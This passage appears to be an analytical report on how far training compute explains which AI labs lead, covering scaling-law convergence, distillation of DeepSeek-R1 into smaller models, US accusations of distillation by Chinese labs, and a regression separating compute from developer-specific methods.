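| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 | 43 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 | 88 |
| 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ | 1.749 | 1.734 | 0.015 | 180 |
| 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 1.724 | 1.717 | 0.007 | 368 |

Ranking the labs by compute gives the correct order in every row, but the difference in loss falls by almost 90%. A person would need far more text than the ideal judge to notice the remaining difference.

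The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best of those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the scores were converging. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call the data sparse.

Techniques that favour large budgets would not prevent this convergence. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in their model a steeper scaling law has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. Such growth can delay convergence on measures with an upper limit, but not stop it.

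A better reply is that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, a leader's model with ten times the effective compute always makes 30% fewer errors than a follower's. Suppose a business gives a model ten million tasks a day. At an error rate of 1 in 100, switching to the leader's model avoids 30,000 errors a day. At 1 in 10,000, it avoids only 300, but if each error is a failed payment or a security hole, the better model may still be worth paying for. The gap in reliability also stays constant when measured by the number of nines (99%, 99.9% and so on).

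Direct competition can also preserve the leader's advantage. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where extra compute no longer matters against humans, since a cheap phone can beat any world champion, but can still matter between two programs. In several games, playing strength rises as a power of training compute, so a program with ten times its opponent's compute keeps the same odds of winning however strong both become. Similarly, a contract that always goes to the best model rewards even a tiny lead, provided the buyer can detect it.

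Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two other limits to their argument. First, a tiny improvement in average loss can conceal a major new skill. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns the rules needed to predict them lowers its average loss only slightly. Second, their scaling law describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach models things that this text doesn't contain, and the returns to compute may diminish more slowly with these methods.

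### Compute for experiments and AI researchers

Compute also helps labs discover techniques. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A technique can also look bad at small scale and work well at large scale, so a lab that can run only small experiments may reject something that would have helped its final run. Forethought adds that large gains are easier to spot, because if a technique gives a 100x gain at large scale, even a poor implementation will beat a carefully tuned older method.

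OpenAI's data fit the idea that more compute allows more research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the rise coincided with more available compute and wider use of Codex, its coding agent, so the figures don't separate the two effects.

More chips could also let a lab run more AI systems as researchers, but these systems don't yet appear able to replace human inventors. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of that method's performance gain, even though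 their experiments cost thousands of dollars in GPU time.

This is one task, and it measures only the most creative part of research. AI already contributes to the rest. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled the post-training of a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague prompt, and that OpenAI's researchers use it to debug training systems and run experiments. Improving a dataset may be especially easy to automate because an AI can try many versions and measure the results. Such work uses a lot of compute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists compute among the bottlenecks that could remain even if agents overcame their lack of creativity and judgment.

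How far this could widen the gap depends on how quickly discoveries spread. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute. The leader's own discoveries double its efficiency each year, the follower's own discoveries improve its efficiency by a factor of 1.5, and each learns the other's methods a year late. The leader's advantage in effective compute is about 13-fold. If AI researchers raised the leader's rate to fourfold a year and did nothing for the follower, the advantage would grow to about 27-fold. But if discoveries spread in three months instead of a year, the advantage would be about 13-fold even with the faster research.

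## How much ground can a lab gain by training on a rival's outputs?

When a compute-constrained lab publishes an efficiency technique, better-resourced labs can use it too. But distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", raises the follower's efficiency multiplier and not the leader's, because a leader gains little from imitating a weaker model. The leader can't reopen the gap by copying the follower, though it can restrict access to the teacher.

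Leading labs also distill their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, describes how developers compress large models into small ones that run on users' devices. The small models are cheaper to run, but making them doesn't improve the lab's best model.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then draws one. Strict distillation trains the student to match all the teacher's probabilities by minimising

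loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 6%. Strict distillation gives the student all of these numbers. Training on sampled text gives it only the token that the teacher happened to draw, usually "Canberra", and the loss is −log q for that token. Averaged over many draws, the second loss equals the first. Sampled text therefore carries the same information with more noise, and the student needs more examples.

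Strict distillation requires the teacher model's internal numbers. A company has these for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model generally see only its text. Companies that accuse rivals of distillation usually mean training on text sampled from a model. Epoch AI calls this use of the term inaccurate but common.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

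*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best public measurements. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples of R1's outputs. Roughly three-quarters were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct solutions. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek reports ordinary fine-tuning on samples, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a rival could do with text alone, although Epoch AI describes the method as strict distillation.

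The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, and MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
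| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The last row is the most informative comparison. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it still did much worse than the model of the same size trained to imitate R1. Imitation also took very little compute. Generating the 4.3 billion training tokens with R1 took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass took about 8 × 10²⁰. This total, which excludes the answers DeepSeek generated and discarded, is about 0.2% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1's main reinforcement learning stage.

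The saving in pre-training compute is much harder to estimate. The largest Qwen student has nearly as many active parameters as R1, so each token of its pre-training took nearly as much compute. Smaller students save more, but how much capability they keep depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model retains 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. The smallest student scores higher than GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but lower on GPQA (33.8% to 49.9%), where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Epoch AI puts the apparent saving at several-fold on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

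If a lab reported only its MATH result, distillation could therefore appear to erase a hundredfold compute gap. Small student models seem to learn problem-solving methods more easily than the broad knowledge that science questions require. Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

Broader sets of tests suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper bound on distillation's savings. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters. These comparisons measure tokens and parameters, which don't convert neatly into compute.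 Based on these cases, Epoch AI's weak guess is that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold.

### Allegations against Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It argued that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

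The three labs probably gained very different amounts from these exchanges. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, suggests a figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's total is about a third of what the company used to distill R1 into Qwen, so the exchanges Anthropic counted probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress, though it could have obtained more from other companies' models.

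The US government soon made similar accusations. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of distilling American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A, 2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI), and calls distillation the core of their AI development, "not merely a supplement".

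That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, and the volumes don't establish it. The advisory refers to billions of tokens, while Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion. Billions of tokens can still matter a great deal in fine-tuning, as DeepSeek's student models show, but only if a lab already has a capable base model. The advisory also lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month after R1, and GPT-5 came out later still. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

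Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Her general denial does not answer the specific claims. Anthropic competes with the accused labs and supports export controls against China, and the US and Chinese governments both have an interest in how the public explains Chinese progress.

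Some evidence comes from outside the dispute. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs in training. Researchers have also compared the words that different models overuse. The results may mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves. Models can also pick up each other's habits from web pages written with AI.

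### Does distillation explain Kimi K3?

Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the claim about Fable 5 by pointing to the dates. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 1 July and Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to pre-train such a model, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5 can't have shaped most of K3's training. But fine-tuning can be quick. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 in 5,000 chip-hours, or about two and a half hours on its whole cluster. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 data at the end of training, though it would have had little time to collect the data and test the result. Xian's argument also doesn't apply to the older Claude models that Moonshot used, according to the advisory.

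Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek* quotes him alongside Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, who credits Moonshot's research on architecture, data and reinforcement learning. Patel adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. If Moonshot did so, it had a smaller compute disadvantage than one would estimate from its domestic chip supply, and less of K3's performance needs to be explained by distillation.

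*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) presents more efficient attention as another explanation for Chinese labs' progress. More efficient attention mostly reduces the compute needed to process long texts, so it probably explains their models' prices better than their capability. Bakker's word "alone" also leaves open the possibility that Moonshot both made large research advances and gained several-fold from American outputs. Nobody outside the company can yet separate the two effects.

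### Can a student pass its teacher?

A model that perfectly copied a rival's would still trail the frontier, because collecting data and training take time. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year and a follower takes three months to do both, a perfect copy is 3.5 points behind when it is released. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is about three to six months behind the frontier, in an assessment quoted by Lawfare. A lab that relies on leaders' outputs would be expected to lag by about that much, but a lab doing its own research with less compute could be just as far behind.

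A student model trained on carefully selected outputs can beat its teacher's average performance. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A lab that can check the answers can train a student on only the successful attempts, and a student that learned them well might beat R1's average. Leading labs can also select from their own models' outputs, so selection doesn't give a follower an advantage that the leaders lack.

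A lab has a better chance of overtaking its rivals if it trains on the outputs of several. A student that equalled one company's model at programming and another's at science might have a higher overall score than either, even without surpassing them in those subjects. But it would have to imitate each teacher almost perfectly, and DeepSeek's students scored below their single teacher on every test in the table.

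A follower can start with distillation and then improve its model through its own reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expects would substantially improve its distilled models. Training on a good teacher's outputs can also get a small model past the stage where it solves too few problems to learn from reinforcement learning. But further progress depends on the follower's own methods and compute. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close enough to the leader that it needs a smaller private advantage in methods to overtake, but it doesn't supply that advantage.

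Compute also affects how much a follower can learn from the same teacher. The larger Qwen students scored higher on every test, though all learned from the same examples. Size isn't the only factor, since a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion. Still, if several followers have equal access to a leader's outputs, the one with the most compute will probably remain ahead.

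### Counting the teacher's compute

The usual formula for training compute counts a token the same whether it comes from a web page or from a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It leaves out the compute used to train that model and generate the token. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's outputs took under 10²¹ FLOP, while training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴.

In a related criticism, the advisory calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. Whether the figure should include the teacher's training compute depends on its purpose. An estimate of what one more student costs can leave that compute out, because the leader would have trained the teacher anyway and adding the full run to every student would count it many times. But judging whether a lab could reach the same capability without a teacher requires including it, or at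 least the cost of developing an equivalent source of training data.

An absolute mapping based on distilled models therefore applies only to labs with access to a suitable teacher. It would underestimate how much compute the first lab to reach a given capability needed, and how much a follower would need if it lost that access.

### If leaders restrict access

Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation too, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. Training on a rival's outputs takes relatively few chips. For a model with K2's 32.6 billion active parameters, one pass through 100 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of K2's pre-training compute. A lab needs more chips to build a base model that can learn from the outputs, and to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

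Leaders can limit distillation more directly by reserving their best models for internal use or selected customers. If they withheld each new model for six months, a follower that needed three months to imitate it would be nine months behind, or about 10.5 ECI points at the current pace. A single company could not impose this delay alone, because followers would train on the outputs of the best model that any rival still sold openly. Withholding also costs the leader sales. If the strongest models stay private, public benchmark scores will understate the leaders' advantage.

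*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October, while the US government had not yet adopted a comprehensive policy on it. If Chinese labs' progress depends mainly on distillation, effective safeguards should make those labs fall further behind even if their compute stays the same.

Moonshot evidently still depends heavily on compute, however much it has learned from American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. If each model were equally far behind at launch, the longer interval would make Moonshot's latest model about three months older on average,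 which is worth another 3.5 points.

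## How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

Leading and compute-constrained labs can both gain from their own discoveries and from published ones, and constrained labs can also gain from rivals' outputs. Data on released models show the combined effect of these gains. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to separate the influences in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score came from compute, from progress shared by all developers, from its developer's own methods (the "secret sauce"), and from factors specific to that model.

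### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. The equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which stops the equation from predicting scores above 100%. The period term takes one of three values, depending on when the model came out. Ten major developers each have their own term, and three groups cover the rest, with small developers as the baseline. The model term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

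Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Any other term can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Multiplying C by M adds β × log₁₀(M) to the right side, so a term of size δ has the same effect as multiplying compute by

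M = 10^(δ/β)

Matching a model released between July 2024 and March 2025 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. This figure comes from dividing the later period's term, 0.692, by the coefficient on log compute, 0.789, which gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. The middle period's term is slightly higher, at 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that period.

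### Why compute explains 32% by one measure and 88% by another

Compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% across the 122 from major developers. The developer explains another 14–18%, and the release period only a few per cent. In the full sample, 47% of the variation remains unexplained. Mertens and colleagues calculated each factor's share by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit.

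At the frontier, however, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This figure concerns how a single top model reached its score, while the 32% concerns differences between models. Suppose five labs each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and get different scores. Compute explains none of the differences, because all five models used the same amount, but none of them could have come close to its score with a thousandth of that compute.

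The frontier figure comes from only two models, the best in the first period and the best in the last. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, and compute accounted for 77% of its performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, and compute accounted for 88%. These percentages depend on the baseline level of compute. Both can be reproduced from the published coefficients with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a baseline of 10²¹ would give 62% and 84%.

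The log-odds rose by 2.5 from one model to the other, a change that doesn't depend on a starting point. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta +0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3. On these figures, the 5,000-fold growth in compute more than accounts for the improvement.

Neither measure gives the chance that the lab with more compute has the better model, but a third result helps estimate it. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from a given amount of compute as one at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much. If this spread follows a bell curve, and two models come from equally efficient developers in the same period, the one with three times the compute scores higher about 70% of the time. This rises to 87% with ten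 times the compute and 99% with a hundred times.

These odds probably understate how well compute predicts labs' ranking. Part of the 41-fold spread comes from errors in the compute figures, and part from specialised models not built to do well on MMLU-Pro. A lab's rank also depends on its best model, so its failures don't lower its rank. But the figures agree with the earlier calculations on copying delays that a tenfold compute lead is fairly reliable evidence that a lab is ahead, while a threefold lead is not.

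### Efficiency by developer

The table gives each major developer's coefficient and the compute factor it implies relative to small developers. The last column comes from a separate regression on the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute. That regression has a different baseline, so its coefficients can be compared only with one another. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Developer | Coefficient, all models | Compute factor | Coefficient, large models |
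|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61× | – |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5× | 2.49 (0.10) |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23× | 2.32 (0.21) |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13× | 2.83 (0.28) |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10× | 2.73 (0.35) |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9× | 2.61 (0.33) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7× | 2.08 (0.08) |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6× | 2.45 (0.22) |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5× | 2.03 (0.18) |
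| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3× | 2.43 (0.20) |

The two top-ranked developers have plenty of chips, and DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, ranks last. But much of the top two's apparent efficiency comes from compute that the regression doesn't count, so the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that scarcity makes labs efficient.

The Nvidia models in the data include Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, then retraining the smaller model on 94 billion tokens with the original as teacher (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*). Minitron's compute in the regression is 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches the retraining alone. Training the original took about 300 times as much compute.

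Microsoft's best-known small models, the Phi series, also learned from a teacher model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that the earlier Phi models "largely distill" GPT-4, although Phi-4 surpasses GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's secret sauce. That is reasonable for measuring what a developer can do with its own compute, but it makes the factor of 61 a poor guide to how much algorithms differ.

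The baseline is also unusual because about 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from 211 base models, and each fine-tuned version is assigned its base model's compute. A small developer that fine-tuned a Llama model is therefore credited with Meta's compute and also benefits from Meta's methods. A small lab that trained a model from scratch would probably look less efficient than this baseline, so DeepSeek's advantage over such a lab is probably larger than 2.3x.

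### Is DeepSeek less efficient than its American rivals?

Among large models, DeepSeek's coefficient is 2.43, below Anthropic's 2.61, OpenAI's 2.73 and xAI's 2.83. With a β of 0.467 in this regression, these gaps are equivalent to 2.4, 4.2 and 7 times as much compute, respectively. If DeepSeek were far ahead of the American labs in efficiency, its coefficient would be higher than theirs.

The standard errors are too large to support a ranking. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.29 between OpenAI and DeepSeek has a standard error of about 0.40, and even xAI's lead of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.35. If we treat β as exact, the 95% interval in the full sample is 0.6 to 8 for DeepSeek's factor of 2.3, and 0.2 to over 500 for OpenAI's factor of 10. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer, which works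 badly for a coefficient that depends on a single developer. They also added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as exceptions to their rule for choosing major developers, apparently because the data include three or fewer models from each.

The regression overstates the compute of DeepSeek's V3. It uses 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula yields if N includes all of V3's parameters. Counting only the active parameters listed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives about 10^24.5, eighteen times lower. Overstating a model's compute makes its developer look less efficient. If the estimates for all of DeepSeek's large models were ten times too high, correcting them would raise the company's coefficient by 0.47 and put it level with or above xAI. But the same error probably affects its rivals, since it would inflate the estimate for any of their models that use a mixture of experts.

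V3 looks far more efficient than DeepSeek's average. With the published coefficients and the inflated compute figure, it gets about 22 times as much from its compute as a small developer would, compared with less than 3 times for GPT-4.5. The regression therefore implies that V3 is roughly eight times as efficient as GPT-4.5, even though DeepSeek's coefficient is lower than OpenAI's. GPT-4.5 still scored higher because its advantage in compute was much larger than V3's advantage in efficiency.

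The regression is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek is inefficient. It does count against a general rule that compute-constrained labs are unusually efficient, because the Chinese developers don't stand out as a group. In the full sample, 01.AI and Alibaba are ahead of Google and Meta, while DeepSeek is behind them. Among large models, DeepSeek is about level with Google, and Alibaba is near the bottom with Meta. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether developers of smaller models were more efficient and found no statistically significant relationship.

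### The compute behind GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues relied on the website LifeArchitect.AI for estimates of the size and training data of 16 closed models, and they acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. One of the models is GPT-4.5, on which the frontier result depends. They estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The regression's compute figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's high estimates of 100,000 H100 chips and 165 days would give only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 35% of full speed, which DeepSeek achieved with V3, Epoch AI's low and high estimates give 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regression's figure is 8 to 36 times larger than these totals.

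With the lower figures and the same β, compute accounts for between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, rather than more than all of it, and is still the largest contributor. Correcting the compute estimates for all the closed models could also change β. If the top models' compute is overstated, the regression underestimates how much they gain from each tenfold increase, which may be one reason β is lower for large models (0.467) than for small ones (1.096).

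Epoch AI's list of the largest models puts GPT-4.5 lower still, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch appears to have inferred this from benchmark scores, so the estimate can't help test whether compute predicts those scores. LifeArchitect.AI's figures have a milder version of the same problem, because its founder, Alan Thompson (2026), includes jumps in scores on MMLU-Pro and other tests among his clues to a model's size, along with prices, chip supplies and private information from labs. He treats an estimate of 2 trillion parameters as roughly 1 to 3 trillion. His estimate for Grok-3 matched the 3 trillion that xAI later disclosed, so the method can work well for size. But his *Models Table* lists mixture-of-experts models by total parameters, and even a correct total overstates compute when only some of the parameters are active.

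Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these 16 models and report that compute remained the main source of frontier progress. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. Compute contributes +1.5 to the log-odds, out of a total rise of about 1.8 implied by the two scores. (The published breakdown gives the total as 2.5, but its parts add up to only 1.2.) However, this check uses the inflated compute figure for V3. The correct figure is only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, which contributes about +0.5, or little more than a quarter of the rise. Most of the improvement then comes from better methods, including any that DeepSeek learned from others.

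The share of frontier progress due to compute therefore depends heavily on which model represents the frontier. OpenAI reached the top mostly with more compute, while DeepSeek got most of the way there with only about four times the compute that Meta had used in 2023. Both results fit the argument that efficiency gains spread without changing who leads, since GPT-4.5 beat V3. They fit less well with the claim by Mertens and colleagues that shared progress and "secret sauce" have contributed only modestly at the frontier.

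### Other robustness checks

Several other checks left the main results almost unchanged. Mertens and colleagues changed the shape of the curve linking compute to scores, replaced their three periods with quarters or a smooth trend, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the major developers. They also tested whether the effect of compute changed over time. The estimates of β rose slightly in the later periods, by 0.13 and 0.16, but the standard errors were 0.17 and 0.19, so the increases could easily be due to chance. None of these checks addresses the errors in the compute figures.

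Separating compute from shared progress is difficult in any study of this kind, because developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar regression of capability on compute and release date, without terms for developers. It estimates the gain from better methods at about 20x a year, with an interval from 7x to 40x, far more than the roughly 3.5x a year implied by Mertens and colleagues' 7.5x. Epoch AI's researchers warn that the overlap makes it hard to say which factor contributed more. A regression that underestimates the effect of better methods will attribute too much of the progress to compute.

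### Does compute set a ceiling?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come close to a replication with a different method. They used the same leaderboard and added over 2,000 models that they evaluated themselves. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute, rather than explaining the average score. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 56% on MMLU-Pro.

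For MMLU-Pro and three of the other five benchmarks, an edge fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's, with the share of new models below it within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This agrees with the regression, which showed no shared progress after the middle period, though both results come mostly from the same open models. The edge rises steadily with compute, but the scores of base models before fine-tuning rise less steadily, and larger base models quite often score below smaller ones.

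Compute therefore seems to limit what a model can score, while data, fine-tuning and luck determine how close it gets. That would explain how compute can account for only a third of the variation and still matter so much among the highest-scoring models. Most models on a public leaderboard are far below the limit. Leading labs work hard to approach it, so differences in the limit itself should matter more among their models than among leaderboard models. Zhang and colleagues don't test this directly, and they warn that a new kind of method could raise the limit at every level of compute.

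How much compute explains also depends on the benchmark. In the most recent data, the upper edge for models with 13 billion parameters is about 94% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's small distilled models also kept more of their teacher's mathematical skill than of its knowledge. A study based on MMLU-Pro is therefore likely to find a larger role for compute than one based on mathematics. When Mertens and colleagues switched to MATH Level 5, shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x and the spread in efficiency within developers from 41x to 186x, while compute's share of frontier performance fell to about 75%.

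Coding is another reason not to rely on one test. GPT-4.5 scores highest in the MMLU-Pro data, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. When the models are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier but is still the largest factor. The exclusion matters more for later models because reasoning models have led the frontier since o1.

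Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. This tenfold gain is larger than the 7.5x of shared progress in the whole regression, and it came from a change in method that began in about the last six months of the data. If a compute-constrained lab had discovered these techniques and kept them secret, it could have matched a rival with ten times its compute. Instead, OpenAI introduced them, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

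## Have the labs with the most compute kept the lead?

The regression's data end in March 2025. The many stronger models released since then provide a direct test of whether the labs with the most compute had the best models. American labs with far more compute than their Chinese rivals have held first place throughout. But other American labs with plenty of compute have fallen behind the leaders, and sometimes behind Chinese start-ups.

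### Which compute to compare

A lab's compute can mean its final training runs, everything it spends on R&D, or all its chips, including those that serve customers. The gap between labs depends on which measure is used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which both disclosed their spending when they went public. The last three rows of the table below follow from Denain and Wu's figures.

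| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Spending on R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs of released models | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spending on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| OpenAI's lead in R&D compute | – | 35× | 23× |
| OpenAI's lead in final runs | – | 15× | 18× |

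OpenAI's spending lead over MiniMax is less than half as large for final runs as for R&D. Of the two Chinese companies, Zhipu spent more on R&D but less on final runs. One reason is that MiniMax also makes a video model, Hailuo 02, which may account for about 40% of its final-run compute but doesn't improve its rank in language models.

The periods don't match either. MiniMax's figures cover most of 2025, when OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on track to reach about $9 billion, or 64 times MiniMax's. Spending also overstates the FLOP used in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run.

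R&D compute is the better measure for predicting who leads, because it covers finding new methods, generating training data and learning from failed runs. Final-run compute would be fairer if followers could skip most experiments by learning what works from the leader. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this. MiniMax used a high share of its compute for final runs, which fits the idea, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

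Outsiders often have to judge the training compute of the newest models from labs' budgets alone. Epoch AI lists no training compute for any Claude 4 model, for example, though it estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. These budgets can be incomplete. Zhipu's figure leaves out the hardware the company owns, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Budgets also cover models that labs train but never release.

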